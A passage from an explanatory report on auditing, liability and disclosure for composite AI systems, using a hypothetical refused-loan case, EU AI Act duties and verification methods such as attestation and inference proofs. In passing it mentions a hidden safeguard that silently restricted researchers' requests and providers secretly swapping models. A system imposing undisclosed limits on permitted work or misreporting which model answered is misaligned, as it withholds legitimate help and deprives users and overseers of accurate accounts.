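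The auditor also has to count the evidence correctly. *AgentS4D* has 328 test cases, but they are variations on 76 tasks, and variations on the same task are not independent. *AgentS4D* therefore calculates its margins of error by resampling whole tasks.

If the system fails, the auditor changes one component at a time. Removing either filter from the hiring example makes the system admit half of each group, which shows that the unfairness comes from the combination. Gringras used this method to find out why splitting questions among workers lowered the scores. Logs showed that the splitting step usually left out the answer options, so the workers had to answer multiple-choice questions without the choices. Gringras then put the options back and ran 200 questions again:

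| Model | Safe answers, asked directly | Split among workers | Split, with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama. The repair also added an instruction telling workers to consider the options, which may account for part of the improvement.

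The auditor needs the provider to let them edit messages and replace or switch off components. In a system with five positions and three candidate models for each, changing the model in one position at a time means testing ten variants. If a fault might appear only when two models change together, testing every such combination adds another forty.

Finally, the auditor repeats the tests after each change, because a safeguard that worked before may not work afterwards. When Ying and colleagues warned the delegating model that it would be responsible for everything its subordinate did, DeepSeek's rate of fully executed tasks fell from 77.6% to 22.4%, but GPT-5's rose from 36.7% to 53.1%. The provider has to announce changes to instructions, filters and routers as well as new models, and keep the old version available for comparison.

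### How much access an auditor needs

These steps require different levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Measure how often chosen questions produce bad answers | Identify the component at fault or know which routes the test missed |
| Logs as well | See the route and read the messages between components | Test whether a different message or component would have changed the answer |
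| Components as well | Test filters and models separately, replace them and run the system again | Examine the computation inside a model |
| Weights as well | Search for failures using the model's internal numbers, or train it further to expose hidden abilities | Fully explain how the model reached an answer |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see more than a system's outputs. Nobody can test every input a system might receive, so the result depends heavily on which questions the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows those questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, which makes problems harder to trace and repair.

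With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push a model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. The weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, testing many conversations can reveal that a model flatters users according to their politics, but can't rule it out. If the model's internal state contained no trace of the user's politics, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt to them. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to receive documents, code and the results of internal tests.

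Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to run output-only tests. These tests measure how the finished system behaves, which is what users experience, whereas training data or a design document may be compatible with many different behaviours. The same test still works after the developer rebuilds the system, and it reveals few trade secrets. In the hiring example, an auditor who saw only the final list of interviews would notice at once that it included nobody from group B. An auditor who had full access to each filter but didn't test the two together could miss this.

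Cen and Alur also write that the results of such tests are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. For a composite system, that is true only if the auditor's requests take the same routes as those of ordinary users, which outputs alone can't confirm. They accept that outputs are not always enough, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much further access an audit should normally include. They discuss, for example, access to a system's "skeleton", a description of its components and how they connect, without the weights. This would be especially useful for a composite system because the auditor could use it to decide which routes and combinations to test.

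Auditors can get deeper access without the company handing over the model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and send them to the company to run on the real one. Auditors could also work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. But the provider of a composite system can arrange this only for the models it controls, not for those it rents.

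## Deciding who answers for the outcome

When a composite system harms someone, a court or a regulator has to decide who should pay for the loss or change the system. With a single model, the candidates are usually the company that made it and the organisation that used it. A composite system can add several more, and each can argue that the fault lay in another company's component.

### A refused loan

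Suppose an online lender uses an AI product to assess loan applications. The product passes each application to an orchestrator that a second company developed. The orchestrator uses two models from two further companies. One, the reader, works out the applicant's income from bank statements. The other, the assessor, recommends a decision.

An applicant earns €3,600 a month from two jobs, but one page of her statements is a bad scan. The reader reports, "€2,400 a month, page 3 unreadable." The orchestrator tells the assessor only, "Income: €2,400 a month." The lender's minimum is €3,000, so the assessor recommends refusal, and the lender's software sends the refusal without anyone checking it. The applicant can't complete her flat purchase and loses her €8,000 deposit.

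| Company | What it controlled | What it could have known | Records it may hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | The choice of product, the €3,000 minimum, whether a person reviews refusals | That the application form gave an income of €3,600 | The form, the statements, the final recommendation |
| Orchestrator's developer | The choice of models, and what each one receives | That its system dropped the reader's warning | Every message in the run |
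| Reader's developer | How the model handles bad scans | That scans sometimes fail, but not what depended on this one | The statements and the reader's report |
| Assessor's developer | How the model weighs what it receives | Nothing about the missing page | The orchestrator's instruction and the recommendation |

The orchestrator made the mistake, since both models responded properly to what they received. The lender could also have prevented the loss by comparing the income figure with the form.

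If one model had read the statements and recommended the refusal, the applicant would have had fewer companies to consider as possibly responsible. However, that model might have ignored the unreadable page without leaving any sign. In the composite system, anyone who has both short messages can see that the warning in the first is missing from the second.

### What the applicant can prove

To win damages for carelessness, the applicant generally has to show that a company was at fault and that this caused her loss. (Many countries restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial, but suppose the law allows this one.) She can prove that she lost the deposit. If the refusal letter gives the income figure, she can also use her payslips to prove that it was wrong, but she can't show why.

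The lender can't fully explain it either. Its records contain only what it sent and the recommendation it received. If it bought a sealed product like Fugu, it may not know which models took part. The orchestrator's developer holds the two messages that would settle the matter, but releasing them would embarrass the developer.

Even if that company has deleted its log, the reader's developer may have kept the report with the warning, and the assessor's developer may have kept the instruction without it. But the applicant doesn't know that either company was involved, and neither company knows that its record concerns her. To match the two records, someone would need a request number that the orchestrator had passed to both. Both companies may also have promised to delete the data they process, and that promise protects the applicant's bank statements as well as the companies.

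### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, called this kind of difficulty the problem of *many hands*. Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) extended it to computer systems, which groups or organisations usually build. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Nissenbaum's argument to machine learning, describes many hands as the problem of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that several moral actors caused. Nissenbaum's other barriers to accountability were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies' ability to own software without liability.

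Even a single model built by one company can have the problem of many hands, where responsibility is hard to assign because many people contributed. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains what changes when the contributors are different companies. Previously, a software company might use other people's components, but it sold a finished product. Now each company runs its component as a service and keeps control of it. The set of companies can also change with the data, so nobody may know the full chain until it has produced its result.

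Cobbe and colleagues conclude that there is typically "no one actor in overall control" of such a chain. Each company can also see only so far along it, a limit the researchers call the *accountability horizon*. They treat accountability as a procedure in which someone explains their conduct to a body, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. This achieves little if it targets the wrong company. In the loan case, fining the reader's developer would not stop the orchestrator from dropping warnings.

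According to a review in Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, the paper shows that often no single entity can legitimately be held accountable. The paper itself makes the weaker claim that one organisation may still be the right one to hold accountable but has become harder to identify. It also describes some companies as "core" to a chain, such as the one whose application starts it or one whose service every later step needs. In the loan case, these are the lender and the orchestrator's developer.

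European data protection law already deals with a similar problem. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that several organisations can be responsible for one chain of data processing. An organisation can be responsible for a part it influenced even if it never had access to the personal data, but it is not usually responsible for the parts before or after. By the same reasoning, a lender that chose the product and set the rules could not escape responsibility just because it never saw the messages.

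### Liability rules written for a single agent

California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But Srinivasan points out in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that the law does not settle which of several companies is liable. Srinivasan imagines an agent from company X that hands work to one from company Y, which calls one from company Z. The agents' interaction causes harm, but no person chose that combination. Srinivasan argues that three established legal rules do not deal well with such cases.

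In product liability, the *component parts* doctrine distinguishes the maker of a part from the company that assembles the product. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine assumes fixed parts, while an orchestrator picks its components as it runs. The objection is strong when an agent finds unfamiliar agents over an open network. It is weaker for a product like Fugu Ultra. Sakana chooses the pool of models and trains the component that selects among them, so a court could reasonably treat the company as the assembler.

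Another rule, *respondeat superior*, normally makes an employer liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, including things it never authorised. Srinivasan therefore reads the rule too narrowly in writing that it requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that nobody authorises each step in a chain of agents. The more basic obstacle to applying the rule to AI agents is that software is not an employee.

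Courts can also hold several wrongdoers liable for the same harm. Srinivasan considers this possible in theory, but argues that without a record of what passed between the agents, a claimant can't show what each company contributed and a court can't divide the blame. This is the post's best argument, and it applies directly to the loan case.

Srinivasan therefore proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff that records which agent acted, its instructions, its outputs and its developer. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that links it to a developer. Legislators would specify how to divide liability, for instance by presuming that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless that developer can show otherwise.

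Srinivasan considers OpenTelemetry's trace conventions essentially the logging infrastructure this would need. But the conventions leave out message text by default. If a legislature only required companies to adopt them, the resulting record could show that the orchestrator called the assessor but not that the orchestrator had left out the warning.

### Whether responsibility disappears

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "accountability fragmentation" for situations like this. Suppliers may keep known risks confidential or be unaware of risks they have created, and some risks appear only when their products interact. The paper calls it "doctrinally incoherent" to hold one company responsible for an outcome that several contributed to. It suggests allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm,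 without reducing the responsibility of the organisation that used the system. In the loan case, the orchestrator's developer would bear the largest share and the lender a smaller one.

That division is fair, but working it out requires the records. "Incoherent" is also too strong, since the law often makes one party pay for the whole loss and leaves that party to recover the money from others.

*Strict liability* does this without requiring the claimant to prove who was at fault. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It would not help the loan applicant, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. It could help someone injured by taking a dangerous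 dose of a medicine on a composite system's advice.

Under *joint and several liability*, the claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies at fault. Suppose a court finds the orchestrator's developer 60% responsible and the lender 40%, and the developer is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the applicant gets €3,200 from the lender. If they are jointly and severally liable, she can collect all €8,000 from the lender, which must then try to recover €4,800 from the bankrupt developer.

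This may be the applicant's best route. She still has to prove that the lender was careless, but her own form and the refusal letter would be good evidence that it ignored a discrepancy of €1,200 a month. She would not need to learn anything about the orchestrator. So someone can still be held responsible in this case, but it may be only the lender. If the lender pays and nobody investigates further, the orchestrator will keep dropping warnings for its other customers.

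Contracts can extend responsibility to suppliers, because a lender that has to pay has a reason to demand records and compensation from its supplier. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) proposes a system of such agreements, in which "each layer is accountable for its contribution" and customers rely on their suppliers' documents and certificates. This could work without new legislation, but a small customer usually has to accept a large supplier's standard contract, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that large providers arrange these relationships to reduce their own legal risk. Assurances about separate parts also don't guarantee the whole, as the two fair hiring filters show. The applicant could still lose her deposit even if the reader's developer and the assessor's developer both truthfully certified their models.

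The remaining option is to shift the burden of proof. Under Srinivasan's presumption, the orchestrator's developer would have to show that the fault lay elsewhere, which would give it a strong reason to keep complete logs. But that developer does not always have the records. When OpenAI encrypted the instructions in Codex, for example, developers who used it held logs they could not read. A presumption against whichever company withholds the records would handle that case better.

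Both versions have precedents. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the staff had caused it. California's Supreme Court held that the people in charge of the patient could be required to explain what they had done. Under the EU's new directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. The European Commission proposed similar help for claims based on fault, which would include the applicant's, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

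This kind of presumption suits composite systems best because it places the burden of missing evidence on a company that could have kept it. Companies should still be able to rebut it. A company may have deleted a message to protect someone's privacy, and a model's developer may have had no way of knowing that a routine request would decide a loan. The presumption can help the applicant only if she finds the right company, so the lender would also need a duty to name its suppliers.

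### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act could make companies create some of these records, but most of the relevant duties do not yet apply. They concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

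The Act's "provider" is whoever puts a system on the market or into service under their own name. In the loan case, the lender could be the provider if it adapted a general-purpose tool to assess loans.

| Duty | Who has it | In force in December 2026? | Does it cover messages between components? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider of a high-risk system | No | It does not mention them |
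| Give deployers instructions, including how to use the logs (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system | No | No |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | No | Only if the log contains them |
| Supply information and technical access (Article 25) | Earlier providers, and suppliers of models, tools and other components | No | Only if the provider needs them to comply |
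| Document the model (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model | Yes, since 2 August 2025 | No |

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives the fuller wording, which includes events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system after release. A lawyer could argue that dropping a warning is such an event, but a provider could reply that a record of the application and the refusal is enough.

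*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors would not satisfy Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI share. It notes that many serious failures come from poor delegation or supervision rather than a single bad output. The paper is about exchanges between people and AI, but its reasoning also applies to exchanges between models. This is only one reading of Article 12, and technical standards or a court could adopt a narrower one.

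Some guides make the duty look more specific than it is. BAUER GROUP's compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*, lists details such as the start and end of each use as mandatory for every log, but the Act requires them only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features.

Article 25 comes closest to requiring access to the messages. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each supplier that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the lender is the provider and needs the orchestrator's messages for its logs, it can insist on them. When someone else turns a system into a high-risk one, the July amendment also requires the original provider to disclose the system's known limitations and allow targeted access for testing. Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million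 or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which the orchestrator's developer could do with one sentence in its terms.

The duty already in force covers the models. The EU AI Act's *Article 53* requires model providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build the models into other systems. *Annex XII* lists what those companies must receive, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and how it interacts with outside software. This information could help the orchestrator's developer choose a reader that handles scans well. It would not help explain one refusal, because it describes the model in general and not what happened in a particular run.

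The applicant's rights are uncertain for now. Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. The amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not this article, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before December 2027. Even then, the lender would have to give the explanation, and it can explain only what it knows. If the logs are kept for only six months, they could easily be gone before the applicant finds a lawyer.

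Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. For a composite system that changes often, it is unclear whether replacing one model in a pool would count as a significant change and end the exemption.

Supervision can also be split between authorities. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, along with most systems built on them when the same company or group developed both. In the loan case, different companies made the orchestrator and the models, so a national authority would generally supervise the system while the AI Office supervised the models.

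The Act also doesn't compensate the applicant. Its fines go to public authorities, so she would still have to sue, though records the Act requires companies to keep could help her.

### The lawsuit over degraded Claude service

A dispute in the United States shows how much a claimant can depend on the company's own account. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service*, reported on 27 July that a subscriber had filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California. The complaint alleges that Anthropic reduced subscribers' access to Claude and made decisions behind the scenes that lowered its quality, and it demands payment for the lost service. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) names the plaintiff as Isabelo Pascual and says the complaint covers both a change on 26 March that used up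 customers' allowances faster at busy times and the faults that Anthropic acknowledged in Claude Code that spring.

Those faults were in the software around the models, but one company controlled both. Unlike the loan applicant, Pascual therefore doesn't have to work out which company to sue. But it would have been hard to prove that the service had got worse for reasons inside Anthropic's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that before the company published its explanation, users felt "gaslit" by its responses to their complaints. That explanation gave dates and causes that no subscriber could have established alone. It also gives other companies a reason to publish less, unless the law requires them to disclose such faults.

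Claims about advertising require less inside information because the advertising is public. In a separate proposed class action, subscribers accuse Anthropic of misleading them about how much usage its most expensive plans included. Anthropic replied in September that the subscribers were ignoring what it had actually promised, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge has since narrowed the case but let it proceed, ruling that the advertising was "plausibly misleading".

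## Choosing what to disclose, and to whom

Most legal duties to record and explain how a composite system works do not yet apply, so providers still largely decide what customers and auditors can learn. A provider that wants others to be able to inspect its product can choose from a range of practices, and a buyer can ask for any of them. Some require almost no extra resources, while others multiply the computing needed for each answer.

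### Notices, labels and pinned versions

The easiest practice is to tell users when a different model from the one they chose handles their request. The provider's software makes the switch, so the provider already has the information. Anthropic's apps show such a notice when Claude Fable 5 hands a request to an older model. Since the company dropped its hidden restriction, these notices have also covered requests about developing frontier models. The drawback, as Anthropic warned, is that a notice helps people who are probing a filter, even if it names only the new model and not what triggered the switch.

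Notices work best for exceptions, because users would soon stop reading them in a product like Fugu, which routes every request. A label in the data returned with each response is more useful there because a developer's program can store it. The label should list every model that contributed, with its version and its job. For Fugu Ultra's server build, it would list GPT-5.5 as the builder and Opus 4.8 as the checker. Sakana withholds this information, while Anthropic's API records a fallback that a developer has opted into.

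A provider worried that rivals will use the labels to copy its router could return a code for each configuration and keep the key private. A deployer might then notice that most of last week's bad answers came from configuration 7 and ask the provider about it, without learning which models it contains. The code would hide only part of how the router works, because a rival could still work out which questions go to the same configuration.

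Customers have to take the provider's word for a label, even if it is digitally signed. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt comes from the party the customer suspects. But a signature stops the provider from later denying that it issued the label, so a false label becomes evidence against the provider. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act, and found that none required that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens they paid for.

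A *pinned version* is a configuration that stays the same until the customer changes it. In a composite system, the pin has to cover the instructions, filters and routing rules as well as the models. All three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 were in the software around the models, so pinning only the model would not have prevented them.

Pinning versions is expensive for the provider, which has to keep old models running alongside new ones. The provider also can't promise to keep a model it rents, because the owner may retire it, and an old configuration keeps its security faults. The provider can realistically promise to keep each version for a stated period and to announce any urgent fix that changes a pinned version.

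A change log costs less than version pinning and helps customers who don't pin. Each entry needs to give the date, the component changed and the kind of change, so that an inspector can compare the dates with the start of a problem. The log doesn't have to reveal a filter's new wording. OpenAI, for example, publishes release notes for ChatGPT.

### A list of components

Software companies already have a format for listing a program's components, where they came from and their known vulnerabilities. It is called a *software bill of materials*, an idea borrowed from manufacturing. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), a US government agency formalised it in 2018. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search its lists to see which of its products contain that component.

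An *AI bill of materials* lists the models and data used in a product. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes one proposal that covers a model's name and version, its architecture, the origin of its data, ethical and environmental considerations, and limits on its use. A buyer could use such a list to check which companies' models are in a product, and a regulator could use these lists to find every product that contains a faulty model.

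SPDX 3.0, a standard for these lists, has sections for AI and datasets, but Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) report in *AIGen* that few practical tools produce compliant lists automatically, and they built one. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes a wider move towards lists that a program can check, including a project by the security organisation OWASP.

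A list of an agent's parts should also record what the agent is allowed to do, which *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues existing formats barely cover. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding standing instructions, initial memory and connected tools. Its sample entry for a file tool gives the version, a hash of the code, the folders the tool may read and write, a signature and the date of the last audit. The proposal comes without a working tool, but an auditor could use such an entry to see that a component meant only to read files also has permission to change them.

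A list also doesn't record which parts worked on a particular request, or what messages they exchanged. In the case of the refused loan, it would have shown the applicant's lawyer which companies might hold the missing messages, which is a large part of what she needed, but not that the orchestrator dropped the reader's warning. How much a list reveals depends on how finely the provider divides the system. If the orchestrator's developer bought Fugu and listed it as one component, the list would not show the models from several companies that Fugu uses.

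### Documenting the system as well as the models

AI companies often publish a model card or system card, which describes how a model works, its intended use and its test results. Far fewer publish one for the finished product. The best evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, for which Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They looked for 45 facts about each agent and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only four developers sent substantive comments.

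Eight of the 45 facts concerned safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%:

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products with tools | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (The paper gives the number as two elsewhere.) Developers had published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30. They reported results from capability tests for nine, but often without comparable information about safety.

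An empty entry means the researchers found nothing in public, not that the developer did no testing. HubSpot, for example, had hired a firm to try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results. The index has no comparison group of single models, so it can't show that composite systems are worse documented. It does show that a buyer who relies on public documents will often find nothing about the safety of the product as a whole.

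Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone can falsely reassure regulators and buyers. The experiments on whole systems support this, since the same model was sometimes much safer or more dangerous as part of a team. Useful documentation for a composite system would include a diagram of the components, the conditions for each fallback, and the share of requests and test results for each route. Running those tests would take the most effort.

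The documentation also needs a date. The AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry records summarised reasoning and an option to see more detail. OpenAI has since encrypted the instructions to Codex's subagents, so a buyer relying on the old entry would expect more visibility than the product now provides.

### Records for deployers and access for auditors

Documentation describes how a system usually works, but to investigate one bad answer, a deployer needs the trace for that answer, with readable messages between the components. Salesforce lets customers export traces for its agents, and Anthropic has begun to offer them from its developer platform. OpenAI has not adopted the proposed audit copy for Codex. Ten of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index provided detailed traces with visible reasoning, and another six showed only summarised reasoning.

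Even where a service can log model calls, someone may have to turn logging on. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, Amazon's Bedrock service does not log model calls by default. The post adds that a log can show that a call took place but not which weights produced the response.

Zhou and colleagues want providers to keep logs of the model, configuration and policy behind each output, and to share them with customers and regulators in a way that protects privacy. They list this as an open problem. It is difficult because the same message can contain a customer's bank details, which the lender already has, and an orchestrator's instructions, which are both a trade secret and the best evidence of a fault.

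Auditors can examine that evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their conclusions. The provider has to supply staff and a safe copy of the system. Outside testing is still rare, or at least rarely public. The AI Agent Index documents it for three of the 30 agents. One is Codex, which the security firm Irregular tested for its ability to find software flaws, attack networks and evade detection. Those tests cover potential misuse, so a buyer worried about lost messages or bad routing would need different ones.

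### Proving which model ran

All of these practices depend on the provider telling the truth, or on an auditor who checks. Two technologies can provide stronger evidence.

The first is secure hardware. Special processors keep a program and its data encrypted while it runs, so even the machine's operator can't read or alter them. When the program starts, the hardware measures the software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer can compare this signed measurement with a published value before sending any data, a process called *attestation*. Attestation identifies the model only if the measurement includes the weights or the measured software checks them.

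Attestation is fairly cheap when engineers set it up well:

| Measurement | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100 | 4 to 8%, shrinking with larger workloads |
| Cai's group, as Song reports | Nvidia H100 | 2.9% with 64 requests at once, 15.4% with one |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Nvidia B200 | 1 to 3% after tuning, 30 to 40% with standard software |

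Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, and they did not measure how long attestation itself takes or test whether the protection holds. Customers must also trust the chipmaker. Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, as noze points out, and the provider a customer wants to check often physically controls the machine.

Some companies already use attestation, though not always for the customer's benefit. noze quotes a Google document on its Private AI Compute service, which gives machines credentials only after they pass a check against Google's "internal reference values". This helps Google keep out unapproved software, but a customer who wants to verify the model needs values that outsiders can check too.

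The second technology is a cryptographic proof. The provider publishes a short code that commits it to a fixed set of weights. For each answer, it can produce a proof that those weights generated that answer from that prompt, and anyone can check the proof without running the model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model. Proving a 4,096-token request took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card and cost about 6.4 cents. Across the models and lengths tested, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation.

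Sable also requires the provider to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because its proofs cover only that version. Its top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Each proof also reveals a little about the computation, and about 20,000 of them would expose secret weights, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights but takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal service needs to process the prompt, according to Song.

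Proving every answer is too expensive at these prices, but proving a random sample may be enough. Suppose a provider promises to serve an open model in Sable's version, and a buyer picks 100 past answers at random and demands proofs. If the provider had swapped the model on 5% of requests, the sample would include at least one swapped answer 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). The provider could not prove that answer unless the substitute wrote exactly the same text. The 100 proofs would cost about $6.40 if each request had 4,096 tokens. Detecting the same swap rate from a 20-point drop in accuracy took about 12,700 questions.

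Song applies random checks inside a single answer. The provider runs its model normally, records the computation and proves only randomly chosen pieces of it. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k checks find at least one bad piece with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

The random choice depends on the provider's own data, so a dishonest provider could keep changing the data until the checks missed every bad piece. With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, even 2^64 attempts would have only about a 2^−41 chance of success. However, the default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the work is wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth takes 691 checks of each kind and about 6.6 times as much proving. The system is also a prototype. A proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds at a lower security setting.

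Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorCommitments* that one lighter method adds less than 1% to the running time of LLaMA2, an older open model, though they measure protection by resistance to particular attacks. All such schemes need the provider's help. A customer alone cannot adopt any of the ten cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest provider that Zhou and colleagues reviewed.

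The buyer of a composite system needs a proof for each model, and also needs to know that the router followed its rules and that the messages arrived unchanged. The first version of Song's system leaves out content from other models, such as outside filters and summaries of reasoning, unless the provider commits to those models separately. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole agent run at once. For one run of a coding assistant, the proof took about 100 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

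Even a perfect proof shows only that the promised system ran. In the refused loan, every component was genuine, so a proof of the whole run would have confirmed that the orchestrator dropped the warning as its code dictated. A provider with limited money should therefore offer readable records before it pays for proofs, unless its customers mainly worry about substitution.

### What builders say they need

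For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who had built systems of several language-model agents. Eight had technical jobs, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer. They asked the interviewees about their work and what they understood by transparency, then looked for common themes in about nine hours of recordings.

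The participants wanted to disclose different information to different people. Developers needed to see what information each agent had at each step, which tools it chose and what messages the agents exchanged. Several participants preferred to give ordinary users a summary of the system's purpose and a clear account of what it could not do. Those who dealt with compliance wanted to trace how the system had used data. One participant complained that agents "talk a lot", which makes their records hard to follow, and wanted a way to jump to the relevant part.

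The "catch-22" in the title came from a participant who considered transparency essential for long-term trust but thought that early customers first want to know whether the system works, and rarely ask how it reached its answers until their business depends on it. Another participant said that developers, too, usually start thinking about transparency "when things don't go as expected".

Nobody can record a run after it has finished. When a customer wants the messages behind a bad decision, the provider may not have saved them. Basic recording therefore has to start before anyone asks for it, even if nobody reads most of the records.

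The study is small, and its participants came from a single organisation, recruited partly through its internal developer groups. They used their own systems at work, but users and auditors who did not build a system may need different things. The study can't show how common these views are or whether the proposed summaries would help anyone. Its distinction between audiences still makes sense, because a summary that helps a loan applicant would be useless to an engineer looking for a lost message.

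### Disclosure in tiers

There are good reasons not to publish everything. Rivals could copy the orchestrator's instructions, and attackers could study the filters. Messages between components can contain private data about people who never used the product. Most users would also gain little from a trace with hundreds of steps.

These are mostly objections to giving everyone the same information. A provider can meet many of them by giving each group what it needs to do its job. For the loan product, the tiers might look like this:

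| Who | What they receive | What the provider withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A description of the system, its suppliers, its known limits and a summary of outside audits | Instructions, filter rules and all customer data |
| Applicant | Notice that AI assessed the application, the main facts used, a request number and a way to challenge the result | Other people's data and the full trace |
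| Lender | Models and versions, a change log, test results and readable messages from its own requests | Other customers' records and the general routing rules |
| Auditor | Routing rules, standing instructions, filters and a copy of the system in which to change components | Whatever the audit does not need |

With this arrangement, the applicant would have learned that the system had used an income of €2,400, and the lender could have used her request number to find the lost warning.

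Tiered disclosure fails when people in the lowest tier are told too little to know that they should ask for more. The researchers affected by Fable 5's hidden safeguard, for example, had no reason to complain to anyone with better access. The provider therefore has to tell even the lowest tier that a switch or restriction occurred, though it can keep the reason secret. This helps attackers somewhat, but otherwise only the provider can detect its own mistakes.

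Tiered disclosure can also fail at the lender's tier. The applicant depends on the lender to look up her request, and the lender may prefer not to find its own mistake. A right to have an independent body examine the record would help, but only if the provider has kept it. The provider also can't easily keep competitors out of this tier, because they can sign up as customers. Contracts that forbid copying reduce this risk but don't remove it, so a provider may reasonably show its most valuable instructions only to auditors.

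In the top tier, a provider may choose and pay its own auditor, and a confidentiality agreement may stop that auditor from warning customers. The agreement should let the auditor publish its conclusions, the limits on its access and any serious unfixed fault. No tier helps when the provider doesn't have the information. If a supplier keeps its model's instructions or messages secret, the provider can disclose only that there is a gap and where it is.

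### Questions for a buyer

A buyer has the most influence before signing a contract, which is also when, according to the interviews, buyers are least likely to ask about these things. These questions cover the main points:

- If a different model from the one we chose answers, will you tell us, both in the app and through the API?
- Does each response identify every model that contributed, or at least the exact configuration?
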